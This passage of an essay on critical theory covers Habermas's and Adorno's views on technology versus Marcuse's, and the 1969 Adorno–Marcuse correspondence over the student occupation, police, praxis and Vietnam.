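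Habermas then used an argument from Arnold Gehlen, a conservative German social theorist, to show that no such technology was available. In purposive-rational action, a person chooses means to an end and adjusts them according to the results. Gehlen saw the history of technology as people handing over the parts of this activity to devices, one after another. Devices first strengthened or replaced hands and legs, then supplied energy in place of the body, then extended the senses, and finally took over some of the brain's control. Technology therefore follows the structure of work. Habermas could not see how people could exchange their technology for a qualitatively different one as long as their bodies stayed the same and they had to work to live. He concluded that if technology is a project at all, it is a project of the whole human species and not of one class or period.

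Habermas accepted that people could take another attitude to nature, treating animals, plants and even stones as partners in communication, and he found the idea attractive. But this would be a kind of interaction, which has a different structure from work and could not replace it in tasks such as pumping water from a river.

Habermas also noticed that Marcuse wavered. In many passages of *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse seems to want new institutions and values while leaving the structure of technical progress as it is. Habermas's evidence includes the sentence in chapter 9 that technics may increase people's weakness as well as their power. He thought this sentence restored the political innocence of the productive forces. Habermas was right about the wavering, but the sentence is weaker evidence than he suggests because it comes from a warning against faith in technology.

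Feenberg replies that Marcuse never proposed to replace technical action with a personal relationship to nature. The phrase about a fraternal nature is Habermas's own. Marcuse wanted people to recognise that natural things have their own potentialities and to design with those potentialities in mind.

Feenberg's more important reply, which he develops from Marcuse's essay on Max Weber, concerns efficiency. Engineers everywhere can define efficiency as the ratio of outputs to inputs, but before they can apply the formula, somebody must decide what counts as an input, an output, a hazard or waste. A dangerous machine may look efficient if a factory's accountants leave out workers' injuries, and wasteful if they include them. This social decision changes the result but not the formula, and engineers will build different machines accordingly.

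Both machines are means to an end, as Habermas could say, but that does not show that technology has only one form. A ramp and a flight of steps are both ways into a building, but an architect who chooses steps keeps out people in wheelchairs. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, accepts both points by separating technology from technical rationality. Human beings may always have had a general interest in modifying their surroundings, but particular groups have also built their own interests, such as profit, into particular technologies. According to Oraldi, Habermas's mistake was to treat technology as only means-to-end reasoning.

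This answer is enough to defend the programme of chapter 9, in which people design their machines to serve better ends. It gives much less support to the claim that these people would have a different science. Feenberg himself says that the idea of a metaphysically inspired transformation of science now has hardly any audience and discredits Marcuse's whole approach.

Agger (1976), in *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*, defends the idea on other grounds. Agger understands the new science as a form of thought free of alienation. People whom society has excluded from responsibility could take part in it, and scientists would lose their privileged status as experts. This recalls Marcuse's 1941 hope that everyone might share expert functions. It is a good argument for changing who does science, but it gives no reason to think that the new participants would discover different laws.

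### Adorno's answer

Habermas thought that Horkheimer and Adorno also secretly hoped for a resurrected nature. Adorno (1968) was more sober about technology in his public address as outgoing chair of the German Society for Sociology, "Late Capitalism or Industrial Society?" Many sociologists believed that industrial technology now determined social life so completely that Marx's concept of capitalism was out of date. Adorno answered that society was industrial in its forces of production and capitalist in its relations of production. He said that firms still produced for profit and that people were still appendages of machines, now even in their most intimate impulses.

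Adorno warned critics not to blame technics for this, and called doing so a kind of theoretical machine-breaking. "Technics is not the disaster," he said. The disaster was its entanglement with social relations. Interests in profit and power had steered technical development, which now also suited the need for supervision, and he thought it no accident that weapons had become the model for new technology. Society had neglected techniques further removed from domination, centralisation and violence against nature, although they could probably have healed much of the damage that technology had done. Adorno gives no examples, but a windmill that villagers can repair themselves would fit his description better than a reactor that only a large company can run.

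In another translation of the address, *Is Marx Obsolete?*, Adorno says that technology "gets matted together with the social relations that surround it". He did not think people could simply take the machines out of capitalism and put them to better use. In his view, forces and relations of production are not opposites, because each contains the other. Nor did he think abolishing the market was enough. In the Soviet Union, he said, the drive to raise output quickly had required a dictatorial administration, and production had become an end in itself.

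Adorno's view falls between Marcuse's two positions. Like Marcuse in 1941, he blamed domination on the social setting, not on technics itself. But he also thought that powerful interests had decided which techniques people developed, so the existing stock of machines was already one-sided. Unlike Marcuse in 1964, he did not trace domination to the basic concepts of science.

### The technological veil

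Adorno explained in the same address why the entanglement is so hard to see. He and Horkheimer had earlier used the term "technological veil" for the way technical uniformity makes society look rational and hides its relations of production. By 1968, Adorno argued, companies and governments were administering production, distribution and consumption together and by similar methods, so society looked like one large system governed by technical necessities. In a department store, the warehouse worker, the sales assistant and the branch manager may all follow the same delivery schedule. None of them seems to be giving the orders, and it is easy to forget that the owners profit from the pace the schedule sets.

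Adorno called this impression a "socially necessary appearance", meaning that it arises from how society really works and not from carelessness, so people can't get rid of it just by thinking harder. The schedule does govern everyone in the store. The illusion is that this makes it rational, when the whole system still follows blind economic laws that nobody has chosen. He said that even the system's beneficiaries have become hard to find, just as the proletarians have become invisible. Still, he insisted that the veil was only a kind of spell.

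### Did Adorno think technological rationality was unchangeable?

Feenberg writes that Marcuse, "unlike Heidegger and Adorno", thought the structure of technological rationality could be changed. Feenberg bases his view of Adorno on *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which he reads as arguing that any control of objects is domination. He says critics who condemn technology as such usually end up retreating into art, religion or nature.

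The 1968 address counts strongly against this reading. In it Adorno regrets that society has neglected some techniques, which he would have no reason to do if he thought every technique was equally a form of domination. Feenberg could correctly reply that Adorno speaks there of other techniques and never of another technological rationality. But Adorno comes very close to Marcuse's idea of liberating mastery in *Aesthetic Theory*, the unfinished book published after his death. He rejects the idea that technology has violated nature, which he thinks people borrowed from bourgeois sexual morality, and writes that under changed relations of production technology could just as well assist nature. He does not say how an engineer would go about this.

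A darker passage in Adorno's *Minima Moralia*, a book of short reflections from his American exile, seems to support Feenberg. Section 19 is about the gestures people have to make when they use machines. Adorno complains that people are forgetting how to close a door quietly because car and refrigerator doors have to be slammed. He sees something of fascist violence in the hard, jerky movements that machines require, and suspects that the power of the engine alone tempts drivers to run people down. On this account, technology harms people through its physical form, whoever owns it.

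The passage is exaggerated, but it is compatible with what Adorno said in 1968. A manufacturer can make a refrigerator door that closes softly. Adorno objects to things designed purely for their function, which leave no room for a considerate gesture. This is close to Marcuse's view that people must build other ends into the design. Feenberg is right that Adorno offered no programme of reform, but wrong to conclude that Adorno thought reform was impossible.

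Adorno does not seem to have left a direct judgment on *One-Dimensional Man* in print or in his better-known letters of the 1960s. He does not name Marcuse in the address, but one remark there bears on the book. Marcuse had written that people could become free only if they repressed the false needs that bind them to the present society. For example, he imagined that without advertising or mass entertainment, people would fall into a painful void and have a chance to think. Adorno agreed that true and false needs can be told apart objectively, but added that no bureaucracy anywhere should regulate them for that reason. Marcuse had not asked for such a bureaucracy, but he had not said clearly who would repress the false needs.

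Adorno did not say who could change the relations of production. He thought Marx had been far too optimistic in expecting the productive forces to burst them, and he found that workers in the leading industrial countries had no class consciousness. The only counter-tendency he mentioned was recent signs of resistance to blind adjustment among "various groups of young people".

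## Why did they disagree over the student movement in 1969?

Adorno and Marcuse disagreed over the student movement because Marcuse thought political action could achieve something at the time and Adorno did not. Neither expected a revolution, but Marcuse thought the students could still weaken the existing order and deserved his support. Adorno thought they had no chance of changing West German society and might even help the far right. When a group of students entered his Institute and refused to leave, he called the police.

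### Outsiders and refusal

Four years before Adorno's cautious remark about young people's resistance, Marcuse went further at the end of *One-Dimensional Man*. He thought advanced industrial society had absorbed most of the working class, so he looked for opposition among the people it had shut out. Freyenhagen, in *Adorno's Politics Revisited*, quotes his description of them as "outcasts and outsiders", including people persecuted for their race or colour and "the unemployed and the unemployable". Marcuse wrote that when they go into the streets unarmed to ask for the most basic civil rights, they know they will face dogs, bombs and jail, and that their refusal to keep playing a rigged game might mark "the beginning of the end of a period".

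Freyenhagen compares these outsiders to the proletariat in Marx, because they can see how the system works, have reason to overthrow it and are able to disrupt it. The last point is doubtful, since the unemployed, unlike factory workers, can't stop production by staying at home. Marcuse himself did not promise that they would succeed. His list of outsiders also did not include students. A student at a Californian university was hardly an outcast, so in supporting the students Marcuse extended his argument to people who had been offered a comfortable place in the system.

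### The occupation and the trial

Adorno had sometimes sided with the students. According to *Em rota de colisão* (Lima and Santos, 2016), he spoke publicly in May 1968 against new emergency laws that would let the government restrict basic rights. At the request of the Socialist German Student League (SDS), he also signed an appeal defending political strikes. But many activists wanted his theory to lead to action, and in December 1968 sociology students handed out a leaflet calling the Frankfurt professors "critical in theory, conformist in practice".

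On 31 January 1969 Hans-Jürgen Krahl, an SDS leader and one of Adorno's doctoral students, set out with a group to occupy the sociology department. Leslie writes in *Introduction to Adorno/Marcuse Correspondence on the German Student Movement* that the students found the department locked and went to the Institute instead. Adorno and his fellow director Ludwig von Friedeburg called the police, who arrested 76 students and released all but Krahl that evening.

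Students then disrupted Adorno's lectures. On 22 April one of them wrote on the blackboard that anyone who let "dear Adorno" have his way would preserve capitalism for life. Three women scattered flowers over him, bared their breasts and tried to kiss him. He tried to resume the course in June but gave it up on the 18th. He also had to testify at the trial of his student Krahl, who cross-examined him. Krahl insisted that sociology students had simply exercised their right to hold a meeting in an Institute room. He received a suspended three-month sentence for defying a ban on entering the university and a fine of 300 marks for disturbing the peace at the Institute.

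Marcuse had been planning to give a small, private lecture at the Institute in the summer of 1969. The seven letters in Adorno and Marcuse's *Correspondence on the German Student Movement*, dated 14 February to 6 August, begin with the planned visit and soon turn into an argument about politics.

### When to call the police

In his letter of 5 April, Marcuse wrote that if he had to choose between the police and left-wing students, he was with the students. He made an exception for serious threats of violence against himself or his friends. Otherwise he would have left the occupiers sitting there. He also refused to come to Frankfurt unless he could hold a discussion with the students, because people would otherwise assume he shared the Institute's position.

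Adorno replied that Marcuse's letter had hurt him and that nobody could judge the affair from six thousand miles away. The Institute was an independent foundation outside the university's protection, so he and Friedeburg were responsible for whatever happened in it. The student leader Daniel Cohn-Bendit had told Adorno that he could call the police only if he was about to be beaten, and Adorno had answered that by then it would probably be too late.

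In June Marcuse specified that he would call the police if there were a real threat of injury, or of destruction of things a university needs for teaching. Adorno answered that he faced exactly this situation, but as Lima and Santos point out, the only damage he had named was graffiti. He also believed that Krahl had staged the occupation to get himself arrested and so hold a disintegrating SDS group together. If he was right, calling the police gave Krahl what he wanted. Freyenhagen defends much of Adorno's politics but thinks he seriously misjudged the situation that day.

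### Was praxis possible?

Despite their quarrel over the police, Adorno and Marcuse agreed on a good deal. Marcuse rejected the "unmediated translation of theory into praxis" as firmly as Adorno did. He meant treating a theory of society as a set of instructions, such as expecting Marx's account of wages to tell workers whether to strike on a particular day. He also wrote that the situation was neither revolutionary nor pre-revolutionary. But he thought there were moments when praxis advanced theory, and when theory kept separate from praxis became untrue to itself. Adorno conceded that such moments existed but denied that this was one.

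Freyenhagen (2014), in *Adorno's Politics*, explains this denial by distinguishing several things Adorno meant by praxis. Adorno meant that revolutionary activity had to wait, not that all political activity was impossible. He thought it had to wait because workers had gained from capitalism and largely accepted it, while the Soviet Union had discredited the alternative. A revolution would also need free individuals, whom he thought modern society no longer produced, and a form of organisation that did not itself become repressive.

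By 19 June Adorno was calling this disagreement the crux of the controversy. He wrote that he would have to deny everything he knew about social tendencies to believe that the German students had "even the tiniest prospect" of changing society. Marcuse answered on 21 July that the students were the strongest catalyst, perhaps the only one, for the system's collapse from within, though they were not revolutionaries. He argued that in the United States they had helped turn more people against the war in Vietnam and had supported agitation in the ghettos. Adorno replied on 6 August that the German situation really was different.

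Marcuse had the stronger argument about the United States, because people can influence a war without being close to a revolution. But his examples did not refute Adorno's claim about Germany. Adorno argued as if the lack of revolutionary prospects meant that lesser action was not worthwhile, although he had assumed the opposite when he campaigned against the emergency laws.

### Coldness

Marcuse had written that the situation was so suffocating that people had to let some air in, even if they knew they could not change it. Adorno took this argument especially seriously, but replied that "we withstood in our time" the murder of the Jews without proceeding to praxis, because circumstances had made it impossible. He thought Marcuse was deluding himself if he could not go on without joining the students' protests over Vietnam, and that people should admit the streak of coldness in themselves.

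Adorno gave the argument in full in *Marginalia on Theory and Praxis*, an essay he was working on that spring. He wrote that an emigrant safe in America had been able to bear the news from Auschwitz, so it was hard to believe someone who claimed to lose sleep over Vietnam. He argued that nobody could go on living without this coldness. In his view, people can identify with distant suffering only to a small extent, and anyone who claims otherwise is pretending to be the kind of person who could exist only in a free society. He did admire the officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, who chose to risk a terrible death rather than do nothing.

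Marcuse replied that praxis had indeed been impossible then, but that "today it is not blocked for us", because a democracy gives people rights that fascism had taken away. He also suggested that admitting one's coldness might itself be a defence mechanism. This was shrewd, since someone who says that everyone is cold has given himself a reason not to act. Adorno's "we" was also inaccurate, because Marcuse had acted against Nazi Germany in a modest way through his wartime intelligence work. Adorno was right that people exaggerate their distress, but a protest against a war can be justified regardless of how much distress the protesters feel.

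### Vietnam

Adorno wrote that protesting against American napalm was ideological unless one also protested against torture by the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam. Marcuse thought this demand inhuman. He argued that, as a general rule, it would excuse the aggressor, because nobody could condemn an attack without also condemning the people who resisted it. In his view, a Vietnamese peasant who shoots the landlord who tortured him is doing something terrible, but not the same thing as a landlord who shoots rebels.

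Marcuse was right that the two killings differ, although the difference does not make torture acceptable. Demanding that people condemn both sides equally can hide how unequal the sides are. Freyenhagen finds Adorno inconsistent on this point. In a 1969 interview, Adorno said he would approve of any kind of action against the military dictatorship in Greece, so he did distinguish between attackers and resisters in that case. Freyenhagen adds that criticism of American methods was more urgent in West Germany and the United States, where many people still supported the war.

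### "Left fascism"

Habermas had accused the student movement of "left fascism" in June 1967, in a debate on the day of Benno Ohnesorg's funeral. A policeman had shot Ohnesorg, a student, at a demonstration. Marcuse called the phrase a contradiction in terms. Adorno replied that Marcuse, as a dialectician, should know that a movement can turn into its opposite through its own contradictions. Marcuse answered that some contradictions are simply wrong, and that the left could not become the right without a decisive change in its social base and aims. He saw no sign of either change.

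Adorno's evidence concerned the activists' behaviour more than their aims. He wrote that they demanded discussions and then made them impossible, put action before everything else, and used the word "professor" to dismiss people, "just as the Nazis used the word Jew". The comparison was grotesque, because a heckled professor kept his post, his rights and his life. Adorno also had stronger evidence: students had shouted down the Israeli ambassador in Frankfurt. According to Lima and Santos, an SDS faction calling itself the leather jackets also wrecked a student's room in March 1969 and wrote on the wall that the intellectual rabble belonged in a concentration camp.

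Such incidents show that some activists were intolerant and cruel, but not that the movement was becoming fascist. Marcuse's test, which considers the movement's social base and aims, is better. The translator of the *Marginalia* suggests in *Yet Another Person's Reflections On Translating Adorno* that Adorno seems to have confused the students of the 1960s with the right-wing students of the 1920s and 1930s.

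### Committees and technocracy

Adorno's more original charge was that the students had become technocratic. They opposed reforms that would turn the university into an efficient training centre, yet he saw the same spirit in their "bureaucratic clinging to agendas", their binding decisions and their countless committees. In the *Marginalia* he calls the leading protesters virtuosos of standing orders. A committee thrown together by chance would demand that the university make its wishes permanent. He thought tactics had also ruined discussion, because each group decided the result in advance and used arguments only to reach it. For Adorno this was instrumental reason again, because the activists had become absorbed in their means and could no longer bear to think about their ends.

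Marcuse had made a very similar argument in 1941, that workers' parties and unions came to resemble the apparatus they fought. Adorno was in effect turning this argument against Marcuse's new allies. But the unions adopted discipline because it helped them to win, whereas Adorno thought the students' procedures achieved nothing. People also need some procedure to decide things together, and an agenda can protect a shy student from a loud one. Adorno himself had opened the correspondence by correcting an "error of form", since only certain people could legally issue the Institute's invitation to Marcuse.

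In his July letter Marcuse accepted that the students had not solved the problem of organisation. They were looking for forms of organisation that could both suit late capitalist society and contradict it. Adorno thought people could find a non-repressive form, if at all, only through theory. Freyenhagen notes that Adorno had once been more open to practice. In lectures of 1956 and 1957 he had encouraged his students to experiment with different ways of living, and it is not clear why he became more critical when young people began doing so in the 1960s.

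### The Institute's money and its silence

Adorno had warned Marcuse that a mass meeting would endanger the subsidies of "our old Institute, Herbert". Marcuse replied that it was not their old Institute, and asked whether the subsidies were really so incidental. He argued that the political content of the theory they had developed in the 1930s now compelled them to take concrete positions, and that to remain the old Institute they would have to write and act differently than they had then.

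Adorno admitted that official money had pushed the Institute towards empirical research. But he defended the results, including a large study of the far-right NPD, and said that nobody would find in them the slightest regard for the funders. Marcuse answered that he had meant the Institute's political silence, not its publications. He thought it ought to oppose American imperialism openly, and said he had heard people identify it with American policy as early as 1965. In his last letter, Adorno replied that the Institute was no more silent than it had been in New York, and that Marcuse had no idea how much hatred he, Friedeburg and Habermas faced.

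Adorno's reply about New York missed Marcuse's point. Silence may have been prudent for refugees in the 1930s, but that did not mean established professors should stay silent thirty years later. Still, Marcuse never explained why an institute, rather than its individual members, should take positions on foreign policy.

### Adorno's case for thinking

Adorno publicly answered the charge of quietism in *Résignation*, a radio talk broadcast on 9 February 1969, nine days after the arrests. Critics accused the Frankfurt School of developing a critical theory of society but refusing to draw its practical consequences. Adorno replied that people were clinging to action because action was impossible. He called the result pseudo-activity, which makes people feel effective without changing anything. His example was do-it-yourself work, in which a man spends a weekend making a shelf that a factory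 could make better and gains some confidence in his own powers.

Adorno admitted that the comparison with politics was imperfect, because human beings make up the society that confronts them, and that society cannot change without the spontaneity of small groups. But he thought that someone who gives up his judgment to join a group has resigned himself far more than someone who keeps thinking. When political action is blocked, he argued, people should keep thinking and work out why it is blocked.

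The *Marginalia* adds that theory can change things because it is independent of immediate practical demands. Marx's *Capital* contains no programme of action, and nobody can learn how to make a revolution from its theory of surplus value. Adorno also points to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and *The Authoritarian Personality*, a study of prejudice that he co-wrote in America. Both had some political effect, although they were written without practical aims. He compares this to physics, where atomic theory led to nuclear fission although scientists had not designed it for that use.

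Adorno was especially firm in opposing violence. He thought barricades were ridiculous against people who control nuclear bombs, and that after Nazism and Stalinism violence would only renew the old terror. This argument is strong against urban guerrillas but much weaker against the sit-ins and marches that most of the students preferred. His image of the locked doors has a difficulty too, since people sometimes learn that political action is blocked only by attempting it.

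### Marcuse's case for the students

In *An Essay on Liberation* (1969) Marcuse developed his remark about suffocation into a theory. He argued that a free society would need people for whom freedom had become a vital need, almost as physical as hunger, so that they could no longer tolerate cruelty and waste. People without this need would rebuild the old society after a revolution. He saw signs of this new sensibility in young rebels' slang, songs and long hair. Adorno was unconvinced. He told Marcuse in June that he had never seen the sense in replacing Beethoven's Ninth Symphony with jazz and beat music, which he called "the scum of the culture industry".

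Marcuse's own earlier work supports the doubt behind Adorno's contempt for jazz, though the contempt itself is not an argument. Marcuse had argued in 1964 that advanced industrial society can absorb almost anything that opposes it, and record companies were already selling protest songs. His evidence of political change, such as the growing opposition to the war, was much stronger than his evidence from style.

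Marcuse also criticised the students more than his reputation suggests. Lima and Santos quote him calling anti-intellectualism the plague of the New Left and insisting that people who want to change the world still have to interpret it. In July 1969 he told Adorno that he had publicly fought the slogan "destroy the university", which he considered suicidal. He thought students should use the university to teach a different kind of psychology and sociology, which they could hardly do if they destroyed it.

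### Later judgments

Freyenhagen defends Adorno as a contextualist, for whom the right political action depends on the historical situation and not on fixed principles. Adorno judged that critics in West Germany should defend a fragile democracy and strengthen people's capacity to think for themselves. His radio talks and his protest against the emergency laws followed from this judgment. After Ohnesorg's death and the attempted murder of the student leader Rudi Dutschke in April 1968, many activists thought the country was approaching fascism and that they had to resist while they still could. Freyenhagen thinks that, in hindsight, Adorno was broadly right. No fascist regime was close, and when a small fringe turned to terrorism in the 1970s, the security services gained power and radical ideas lost credibility.

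But hindsight also gives reason to doubt Adorno's fear that the movement would inflame the fascist potential in Germany and turn fascist itself. Freyenhagen describes a small violent fringe, which does not support a fear about the movement as a whole. He also finds a gap in Adorno's theory. Adorno wrote that humanity needed to become "a self-conscious global subject" to change society, but he addressed individuals and never explained how they might come together. Marcuse at least gave a first answer to that question with his account of outsiders.

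Lima and Santos argue against treating Adorno and Marcuse as opposites. They count about twenty letters on the dispute between 1967 and 1969, and the seven that were published show it at its angriest. They also think Marcuse was judging mainly the American movement and Adorno the German one, which was more hostile to intellectuals. In an unpublished preface to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Adorno had welcomed young people's resistance to the administered world and hoped the book might help them avoid blind action. In his letter of 6 August he again praised the students, writing that they had "interrupted the smooth transition to the totally administered world", though he also saw a little madness in the movement.

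Their argument explains much of the disagreement over what the students could achieve, but less of the quarrel over Vietnam and coldness, in which both men were judging the same war and their own responses to it. Adorno still wanted to settle these questions in person and wrote to ask Marcuse to visit him in Zermatt, in the Swiss Alps. Adorno died of a heart attack on 6 August, the day his secretary typed the letter.
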